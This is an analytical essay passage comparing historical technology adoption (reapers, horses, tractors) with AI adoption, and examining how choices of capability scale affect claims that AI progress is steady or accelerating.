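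## From matching performance to replacing the worker: horses, tractors and office tasks

The threshold a machine has to beat is what it would cost the buyer to get acceptable work done without it. Unlike a poverty line, which is the same for every household in a survey, this threshold varies between buyers. A machine can therefore match a worker's performance years before most employers have a reason to switch, or be worth buying while its work is still clearly worse.

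### Reapers and the size of farms

A mechanical reaper cuts grain that workers would otherwise cut by hand. Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, recounts that Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, but that American farmers bought few of them until the mid-1850s. In 1966 the economist Paul David put much of the delay down to the size of farms. A reaper cost its owner about the same each year whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, but it saved wages on every acre. It therefore paid only on farms whose acreage of grain was above a threshold:

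threshold = yearly cost of the reaper / wages saved per acre

Suppose a reaper costs $40 a year and the typical farm has 20 acres of grain (the numbers are made up). The table compares a district where two-thirds of farms have between 12 and 33 acres with one where two-thirds have between 7 and 54.

| Wages saved per acre | Threshold | Similar farms: share buying | Varied farms: share buying |
|---|---|---|---|
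| $0.50 | 80 acres | 0.3% | 8% |
| $1 | 40 acres | 8% | 24% |
| $2 | 20 acres | 50% | 50% |
| $4 | 10 acres | 92% | 76% |
| $8 | 5 acres | 99.7% | 92% |

If the saving per acre grew by 5% a year, the share of farms with a reaper would rise from 10% to 90% in about 26 years in the first district and 53 in the second. The reaper never improves in this example, and becomes worth buying only because wages rise.

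David thought something like this had happened in the American Midwest, where railway building bid up wages while farms were getting larger. He estimated that the threshold was 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage in 1849–53, but only 5 acres above it over the next four years.

However, average farm size is a poor guide to how many farms lie beyond the threshold. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, applied David's threshold to the whole range of farm sizes in Ontario, and the resulting estimates followed the actual spread of reapers. Pomfret also found a critical region, the steep part of the S-curve, where changes in wages or farm size that had previously made almost no difference suddenly had a large effect. Improvements to the machine, including a model that needed one operator instead of two, mattered most. Farm size came next,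 then wages and prices, which David had put first.

The model's weakest assumption is that each farmer buys a reaper for one farm. As Rhodes explains, the economist Alan Olmstead objected in the 1970s that farmers often shared machines, so the relevant acreage was everything a reaper would cut. He also objected that David had treated the crude reaper of the 1830s as equal to the much better one of the 1860s. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) later found that a surprisingly large number of early buyers had small farms. There is still a threshold when farmers share machines, but farm size becomes a poor guide to when a farmer will cross it.

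Economists have a rival explanation for adoption curves, which Geroski, in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, calls the "epidemic" model. In this model, people are slow to adopt a technology because they don't yet know enough about it, and they learn about it from those who have it. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls deliberately assuming the opposite, that everyone is fully informed and buys as soon as doing so is profitable. Both models produce an S-curve over time, so the shape of the curve can't show whether people who haven't yet bought lack information or wouldn't yet profit from buying.

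### Horses in the age of steam

Jones says that steam engines got 20% better each decade for 200 years from 1700, that horses "didn't notice" for the first 120 of those years, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

Demand for horses rose for most of the nineteenth century, though it should have stayed flat and then fallen if engines had only competed with them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a LessWrong forum post by an economist writing as tim h, reports that twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, before the railway between them opened, and only one by 1833. But the railway brought far more goods and passengers to its stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

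Horses were replaced suddenly and almost completely on the coach route, but someone who watched only that route would have been badly wrong about horses in general. Canals had already caused a similar false alarm. A horse can pull about fifty times as much in a barge as in a cart, so some observers expected canals to greatly reduce the demand for horses. But cheaper transport led people to send more goods, and overall demand for horses held up.

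The fall came with a different machine, the internal combustion engine. The historian Matthew Lowenstein points out in an interview published by the Hoover Institution that even this engine could not displace horses by itself. Farmers also needed trucks, combine harvesters and roads good enough to get produce to market. Steam engines had improved at work that left plenty for horses to do, and then petrol engines started taking over the rest, so horses were not displaced by a single line of engine progress that rose for two centuries.

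### Forty years of tractors

According to tim h, the US horse population was 70% below its peak in 1950 and 85% below it in 1960. Jones's dates for the American collapse, a 90% fall between 1930 and 1950, therefore can't be right.

In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) give the most detailed figures for farms. They estimated the pulling power of all working animals and all tractors, in millions of horsepower.

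| Year | Animals | Tractors | Tractors' share of power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 72% |

(The last figure in the final column is for 1959.) Animal power fell by 53% between 1930 and 1950. Even in the twenty years of steepest decline, from 1940 to 1960, it fell by only 78%. Jones's figure of 90% is about right for the whole decline in farm horses and mules, which took four decades, from 26.7 million in 1918 to about 3 million in 1960.

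Tractors' share of farm power took about 32 years to go from 10% to 90%, which is slightly slow by historical standards. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* cites a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years. In log-odds, the tractors' share rose by 1.7 units in the 1920s, 1.0 in the 1930s and 1.4 in each of the next two decades, so a steady S-curve describes its growth fairly well. But the share overstates how fast tractors replaced animals. It nearly quadrupled during the 1920s while animal power fell by only about a fifth, because farmers added tractors much faster than they gave up horses.

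The number of horses away from farms did fall suddenly. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 89% in fifteen years, most of it in the last five. Jones's description fits these horses well, though their decline came before 1930 and they made up a small part of the total.

### Why farmers kept both

Early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) concludes that these tractors could not have replaced horses on corn farms at any price. A farmer who needed horses for one job in June had to feed them all year, so he might as well use them for other jobs too.

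The McCormick-Deering Farmall, the first tractor that could work among growing row crops, came out in 1924. General-purpose models like it made up 38% of tractor sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Rubber tyres, introduced on new models in 1932, let tractors take over hauling. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s, yet in 1940 four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules.

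Tractor adoption depended as much on the region as on the machine. In 1940, 45% of farms in the northern plains states had a tractor, compared with fewer than 4% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. The national adoption curve combines regional curves that began at different times, so it is less steep than most of them.

Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. Their real price in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level, and feed prices fell too. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this kept horses competitive for longer, especially in the South, where farmers could buy animals that northern farms and cities no longer wanted. Earlier researchers kept finding that horses and tractors cost about the same because the price of horses had adjusted until they did.

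Manuelli and Seshadri give this less weight. They built a model of farming in which every farmer is fully informed, can borrow freely, has access to a perfect rental market and chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. Fixing horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changed the spread of tractors in this model, because the purchase price was a small part of what a horse cost. Tractor quality and farm wages mattered much more. By their estimate, the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s, which made horses expensive to keep because they need so much care. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. With quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far fewer tractors than there actually were.

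They conclude that farmers weren't slow at all. Their model tracks the number of tractors closely, but this is less impressive because they chose some of its settings to match the real numbers in 1910 and 1960. The model is less accurate for horses, whose numbers fall too quickly in it after 1940. Some farmers kept old animals they were fond of. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that left American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6%.

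On either account, the human and animal reference changed over time. Cheaper horses delayed the switch to tractors, and more expensive labour later sped it up. A forecast based only on improvements in tractors would have got the date wrong.

### The colts went first

A farmer with a healthy eight-year-old horse has already paid for it, so switching to a tractor saves money only if the tractor costs less than keeping the horse. A breeder deciding whether to raise a foal must consider what horses will be worth in several years. Breeders therefore stopped raising foals long before farmers stopped using horses.

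Olmstead and Rhode found that when the price of a grown horse fell by 10% relative to the cost of raising one and stayed down, the number of colts per adult animal eventually fell by 7–9%. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stud animals peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds ten years later. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15–30% of the power farmers were adding, although they still supplied most of the power in use. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing half the colts needed to maintain the population. The average working animal was about nine years old in 1923 and over twelve and a half in 1935.

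The figures for new animals, rather than the total, were a good early warning. The nearest equivalent for an occupation is probably whether employers replace people who leave.

### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had in farming (*The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, 1983). A year earlier he had written that computers were taking over white-collar work, "first simple and then increasingly complex mental tasks" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

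Output per worker usually rises with new technology, but Leontief also distrusted the common belief that this rise shows workers are becoming more valuable. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he applied the same measure to farm animals. If the harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, the harvest per horse rises every year until no horses are left.

Most economists reject the analogy. When Leontief was writing in 1982, American unemployment was above 10% and he expected it to keep rising, but it has generally been far lower since. Economists also say that he assumed a fixed amount of work, whereas cheaper production leads people to buy more and creates new kinds of job. Canals and railways did this for horses. But tim h points out that all these arguments would have sounded right in 1900, when they had been true of horses for centuries.

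Joel Mokyr and two other economists argued in 2015 that machines cannot have a comparative advantage in everything, so most workers will still have useful tasks. tim h accepts this logic but uses an invented example to show why it did not save the horse. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs and the horse only 5, so the horse should plough. But the horse's day of work is worth only the 10 ton-miles that it frees the tractor to haul. If that hauling is worth less than the cost of keeping the horse, the owner does better without it.

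Readers of the post pointed out that tractors made feed cheaper, so the cost of keeping a horse should have fallen along with the value of its work. Olmstead and Rhode's figures suggest that the cost stayed up because horses also took the farmer's time, which did not get cheaper. By 1944 tractors were saving American farmers about 1.7 billion hours of work a year, including 760 million hours that had been spent looking after animals.

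In a reply to readers, tim h turned the question into a small model of human wages:

output = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

Here *L* is the number of workers, *K_h* is the equipment they use and *K_r* is equipment that runs without them. *A_h* and *A_r* measure how productive each way of working is. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so when automated equipment improves, they stop buying equipment for people. If α has its usual value of two-thirds, wages are proportional to A_h^1.5 / A_r^0.5. Wages hold steady if *A_h* grows a third as fast as *A_r*, but fall by almost 2% a year if *A_h* grows at 2% a year and *A_r* at 10%.

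This model assumes that machines can produce everything people can, which is the point in dispute. It shows that nothing in economics rules out Leontief's fear, and that even if machines can do this, the outcome depends on how two growth rates compare. We can't predict from the history of horses which rate will be higher. But that history is a reason not to rely on past reassurance, because demand for horses was strongest shortly before it collapsed. Demand later recovered in part, and in 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, almost all of them for recreation.

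### Thirty thousand questions

Jones's own job is the fastest of the three cases. Anthropic staff were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. Within six months of Claude becoming good enough to help, the number of questions coming to Jones had fallen by 80%, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

Even if Claude had taken over all 4,000 of the questions that staff used to answer, those would make up only 13% of its total. Some of the rest may reflect hiring, but most were probably questions that nobody would have bothered a busy colleague with. Jones's chart fits this reading, since the number of answers from staff declines gradually while the number from Claude rises sharply from October 2024. This looks a lot like the railway case, with a sudden loss on one route and a great deal of new traffic. Answering questions was also only one part of Jones's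 work, and losing it left more time for research.

Programming seems to have changed almost as quickly. The claim that coding agents transformed software work within nine months of 2025 is the impression of people worried about AI takeover, not a survey result. It is plausible because programmers face unusually low barriers to adoption. They can install an agent in minutes and often check its work by running the code. Unlike farmers who already owned horses, they also don't have to wait for an earlier investment to wear out. But as Narayanan observed, companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers to decide what to build and whether the result is good.

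### A quarter of businesses

The wider economy has moved much more slowly. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. (McKinsey must have surveyed a different mix of companies, since more of them report a profit effect than the Census Bureau's report any use.)

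These figures are compatible with Jones's if firms reach their thresholds at different times. Suppose each firm switches completely within six months of AI becoming worthwhile for it, but the dates when that happens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. The share of firms using AI would then take about 13 years to go from 10% to 90%. Each firm would change suddenly, as in Jones's account, but the national statistics would rise gradually. The Census Bureau's figures do vary widely by industry, with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms using AI.

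Much of the difference between buyers comes from the cost of mistakes. Take a task that costs $100 when a worker does it. An AI attempt costs $2, someone spends $20 worth of time checking it, and if it is wrong the worker does the task after all. If *p* is the AI system's chance of success, the average cost is

22 + 100 × (1 − p)

dollars, which is below $100 as soon as *p* passes 22%. Now suppose that nobody can check the work cheaply and that a mistake costs $2,000. A worker who makes one mistake in a hundred costs $120 per task on average, including the damage. The unchecked AI system costs 2 + 2,000 × (1 − p), so it has to succeed 94% of the time to be cheaper. The two thresholds are 4 units of log-odds apart, almost the width of a whole crossing. A new employee who asks Claude how to run a program finds out at once whether the answer works. An accountant signing off a company's books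 may not find out for years.

Replacing a worker is harder still when assignments are long, because the chance of an undetected mistake grows with the number of steps. Jobs also combine many tasks. GDPval compares single pieces of office work, so a model could match professionals on all of them and still be unable to do the work in between. Similarly, an early tractor could beat a team of horses at ploughing, but the farmer still needed the horses for other work.

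Firms may also have to reorganise before a cheaper method pays. In one early survey in North and South Dakota, 44% of farmers who bought a tractor took on more land, an average of 139 acres each. They needed the extra land to make full use of the machine, and finding it took time and money. Similarly, a company that gives its staff an AI system but keeps the same procedures and deadlines may not make full use of it.

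McKinsey's flat 37% is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The question is scored all-or-nothing with a very low pass mark, so a company that gained 1% last year and 10% this year counts the same in both. Profit can also miss real gains. If competing firms all cut their costs, they tend to cut their prices too, and customers get most of the benefit. Olmstead and Rhode think this happened with tractors, which freed so much land from growing horse feed that they almost certainly lowered the prices farmers got for their crops.

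## Whether the underlying progress is steady

Jones describes progress in engines and chess programs as steady, which means equal gains in equal times. Checking this requires an *interval scale*, such as metres or degrees Celsius, where equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. AI capability has no interval scale that everyone accepts, so the same results can look steady, accelerating or slowing depending on the scale a researcher picks.

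### One set of scores, three histories

Suppose each year's best model attempts the same long task many times. The table below gives made-up success rates and shows each year's gain measured in four ways.

| Year | Success rate | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Doublings of half-life | Doublings of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | | | | |
| 1 | 27% | 15 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
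| 2 | 50% | 23 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 73% | 23 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 88% | 15 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The log-odds column treats the task like a game of chess, and progress is perfectly steady. The half-life column treats it as a long chain in which every minute carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, and progress speeds up every year. The last column assumes the task has many independent solutions, any one of which is enough. If a model finds an average of λ solutions per attempt, it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−λ), and λ takes longer and longer to double.

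All three curves fit the five success rates exactly. Someone who knew how the task worked might have good reason to prefer one, but the scores alone show only that each model was better than the last.

### Order and spacing

Adding more benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. We can stretch some parts of any capability scale and squeeze others while keeping the models in the same order. If we then redraw each benchmark's response curve to match, every predicted score stays the same, so no set of scores can show which scale is right.

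Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every benchmark to follow a logistic curve. The curves can differ in steepness but not otherwise in shape, and that assumption determines the size of the gaps between models. Designers of IQ tests similarly traditionally converted people's ranks into positions on a bell curve, so a rise from 85 to 100 equals a rise from 130 to 145 only by convention.

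Epoch AI is more confident about its own scale. Its guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, calls the scale linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The guide also treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. But nobody has measured impressiveness separately, so the claim depends on the assumption that all the benchmarks share one type of curve.

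The spacing between models on a capability scale can change a lot while their order hardly changes. Zhu (2026, *The Price of Intelligence*) built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Ten benchmarks linked older models to newer ones, and six of them showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu left out those six, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one. But the part of the price fall that came from rising capability shrank by about half under two of three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, the change was smaller and might have been zero.

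### What an Elo point means

Part of this objection doesn't apply to Elo ratings, because differences in Elo predict results that people can check. A gain of 100 points should multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8 against any opponent. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, then A is 400 points above C and should score 91% against C. If the scale's spacing were wrong, predictions like this would fail. Sonas found evidence of such a failure, in which ratings from games between computers exaggerated the computers' gains against people.

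In chess, Elo also measures roughly what people want to know, because being good at chess mostly means beating other players. Programmers spend little of their time in contests. If one AI model outscores another in 999 programming contests out of 1,000, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but that doesn't make it a thousand times as useful to an employer.

The same gain on Epoch AI's index raises a model's odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks, because the benchmarks have different slopes. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

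Elo doesn't escape the whole objection, because the invented ExpElo scale fits the same results equally well.

### From five hours to twelve

Minutes of human work, like index points, are probably not equal units of capability. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719, a difference of 426 minutes. If every extra minute were an equal gain in capability, that single version step would have added more than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

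Hardly anyone would accept that. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, but a better estimate would not solve the problem, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

The step was 1.3 doublings, or a little over eight months of progress at METR's long-run rate. That is still fast for two models released two and a half months apart, but it isn't absurd. One reason to prefer doublings is that a somewhat harder task can take a person many times as long. Someone who can do a sum in a minute might need months of study before managing an undergraduate proof, but few people would call the proof tens of thousands of times as hard.

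The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. The same progress is therefore close to a straight line when plotted as a test score and an exponential curve when plotted as the horizon in minutes.

Doublings of a system's time horizon may not be equal steps, since Fithian found the later ones harder. Among very long tasks, though, later doublings could be easier. If a year-long project needs few skills that a month-long one doesn't, the horizon of a system that acquires skills at a constant rate will grow faster and faster.

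Minutes are still the right unit for some purposes. A company that pays by the hour may care how much paid work it can hand to an AI at once, regardless of what that implies about intelligence.

### Forecasting without a true scale

The best reply to the objection is that quite different measures agree substantially. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. Their scale uses no information about how long tasks take people, so the agreement is evidence that both measures track something in common. On that line, the steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale corresponds to time horizons that grow 7.6-fold a year.

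Many forecasts also don't need a true scale. To predict when models will score 50% on a benchmark, a forecaster needs the trend on some capability scale and the benchmark's response curve on the same scale. Stretching the scale and redrawing both to match doesn't change the predicted date. But the forecaster does need a scale on which the past trend has a simple shape, and has to assume that the shape will continue.

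The problem with this reply is that some scale will always make progress look steady. If each level of capability is labeled with the date on which the best model first reached it, progress is one year per year by definition. Calling progress steady is therefore informative only if the scale was chosen independently of the trend. Jones's claim about chess meets this condition, because chess officials chose their scale before anyone used it to argue about AI.

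### The change of pace in 2024

A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't give it a sharp corner, so a sudden change of slope is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gentle curve is.

Epoch AI first reported such a change in its index, where the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested the idea more thoroughly on four measures:

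- the capabilities index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index made from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index made from WeirdML, the test of writing unusual machine-learning programs.

Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions against what came next, then added another observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. Because a cluster of releases can look like a burst of progress, Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between record-setting models.

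On three of the four measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier kinds. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact size or form.

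WeirdML was the exception, in that a single straight line fit its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be due to its unusual conditions, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

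### Sharper tests

The main objection to this finding is that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones, so they separate models of similar ability more sharply.

A statistical model can account for steeper slopes only if it estimates them correctly. Suppose a new AI model raises the score on a benchmark from 27% to 73%, a gain of two units of log-odds. If the benchmark's true slope is 6, capability has risen by a third of a unit. If the fitting program puts the slope at 4, the estimated gain will be half a unit, which is 50% too much. This error could well occur, because the program's penalty for extreme values tends to pull steep slopes down.

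The newer benchmarks also lean towards mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are particularly good at these tasks, so adding these benchmarks may have tilted the index in their favour.

METR's tests could have a similar fault. They combine very short software actions, often a single step, with much longer tasks. Success on a long chain of steps rises steeply once each step becomes reliable, so models that improved at a constant rate could seem to speed up when they moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The index and the time horizons would then be distorted in the same way, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

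This objection predicts WeirdML's straight line, since WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, but Epoch AI's explanation predicts it equally well. The size of the acceleration gives some reason to think it was at least partly real. Even if the whole 1.5-fold difference in slopes had passed into the index, it would explain only a 50% speed-up, and Epoch AI found 90%. This isn't decisive, though, because the penalty may also hide part of the true difference in slopes.

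### Jumps in older technologies

Some older technologies changed much more abruptly than this. AI Impacts looked for such cases to get a starting estimate of how likely sudden progress in AI is (*Discontinuous progress investigation*). As in its study of chess, it measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends and reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years.

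The record for the height of man-made objects has several jumps. According to AI Impacts (2015), a balloon reached 4,000 metres in 1784, a jump equal to about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The Paris gun, a German weapon of the First World War, sent a shell to 42,300 metres in 1918, a jump of 227 years, and a V-2 rocket reached 85,000 metres in 1942, a jump of 120 years. Height in metres is an interval scale, so no S-shaped response curve could have produced these jumps. AI Impacts also reports a jump of about a thousand years in the maximum brightness of artificial light, which came from argon flashes.

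The choice of scale still affects the estimate of the old trend. Suppose a record stands at 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive decades and then reaches 64 in the next. If the trend was a doubling every decade, the record should have been 16, and the jump puts it 20 years ahead of the trend. If the trend was a straight line through the last two values, the record should have been 12, and the jump puts it 130 years ahead. AI Impacts partly dealt with this by counting a jump as robust only if it still appeared when the group slightly changed how it extended the trend.

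Gaps in the historical record can also make progress look sudden. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seem to represent more than a thousand years of progress, but AI Impacts thinks this could easily reflect ignorance of earlier machines.

The 37 trends contained fifteen clear jumps, so technology doesn't always progress steadily. These counts don't give a reliable probability of a jump in AI, because the group looked for abrupt cases and many of the trends cover centuries. In chess, one of the closest comparisons, the largest jump was the four-year one in 2008.

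### What drove the gains of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides new evidence about the pace of AI progress. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The paper proposes this loss as a shared measure of progress. The loss has no pass mark, so all-or-nothing scoring can't make it jump.

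*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample is small and that OpenAI's newer models split text into tokens differently. He also notes that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but doubts that this is the explanation. The figures also show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although people who used both models could hardly have missed the difference.

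Loss did not reflect that improvement because most of it came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. A report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

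| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3 the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. 机器之心 reports that METR found no speed-up in Epoch AI's index in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR has since suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

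The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. The company's strongest internal model in November 2026 was at 0.225, which implies a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. That is roughly twice as fast, but it compares an unreleased model with released ones. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, had reached only 0.237.

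Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability over the past few years to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the very strongest models could be exceptions. Kaplan also says that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

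Gains from better algorithms are also hard to separate from gains from more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that adopted this design while expanding its training runs could credit the gain to either the algorithm or the added computing power.

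If Kaplan is right, there is less reason to expect smooth progress. Data centres take years to build, so outsiders can see growth in computing power coming, but a better training method can spread through a company's models within months. o1 scored 15 index points above GPT-4o with no change in loss.

### Telling acceleration from a threshold effect

A sudden change in results on one test can come from steady progress or from a real acceleration. Comparing results on tests of different difficulty can show which it was. Suppose a system's skill rises by one unit a year, and there are three tests: easy (difficulty 4), middling (8) and hard (12). In the last column, the rate of progress instead doubles at year 8.

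| Test | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10, steady | Year 10, accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| Middling | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Hard | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |

Under steady progress, someone who followed only the easy test would think progress had slowed after year 8, and someone who followed only the hard test would think it had sped up. In log-odds, all three tests gain two units in each two-year period. If the rate of progress doubles, the gain on all three rises from two units to four. A real acceleration therefore speeds up log-odds gains on the same date across tests of very different difficulty, while a threshold effect speeds up raw-score gains on different dates, as models reach the steep part of each test.

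This comparison works even if the logistic curve is somewhat wrong. An error in the curve's shape would make the log-odds speed up or slow down at about the same *score* on every test, and models reach that score on different dates. In practice, the easy test is of little use, because the two versions of year 10 have error rates of one in 400 questions and one in 3,000, and a few faulty questions would hide that difference. Researchers need several tests on which models get middling scores at the same time.

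Comparing developers provides another check. If part of the capability scale were stretched, each company's models would seem to speed up whenever they reached that part. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration occurred only at OpenAI. The capability estimates of Ho and colleagues are consistent with this.

| Developer | From | To | Months | Gain |
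|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (1.60) | GPT-4o (1.77) | 14 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (1.77) | o3 (2.51) | 11 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.0 (1.40) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81) | 11 | 0.41 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81) | Claude Opus 4 (2.26) | 11 | 0.45 |

Anthropic's models improved at a nearly steady pace over much of the same range, from 1.81 to 2.26. A scale stretched in that range would have made both companies' models seem to speed up, so it can't explain why only OpenAI's did. The difference could still come from a scale weighted towards the skills that OpenAI trained hardest, and there are too few models to establish exact rates.

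According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but in late 2025. Many people credit this second speed-up to AI systems helping with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't be the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, made later by a different company. The cause matters for forecasts because a company can make that switch only once, while help from AI could keep growing as AI improves.

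The public evidence doesn't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that both causes contributed and that AI labour was already making progress about twice as fast.

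In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked for signs of acceleration outside benchmarks, where nobody has to choose a response curve. Revenue at the leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic. Computing prices might have been rising, which would be expected if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips grew. Both are measured in money, which avoids the scale problem, but factors other than capability also affect them.

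A one-off leap can also look like a lasting acceleration until enough time has passed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that this explains OpenAI's loss figures. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the loss should go back to falling slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep it falling at something like 0.156 a year. The fast stretch had lasted only nine months when Pachocki published the figures in November.

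## Mathematics, 2024 to 2026

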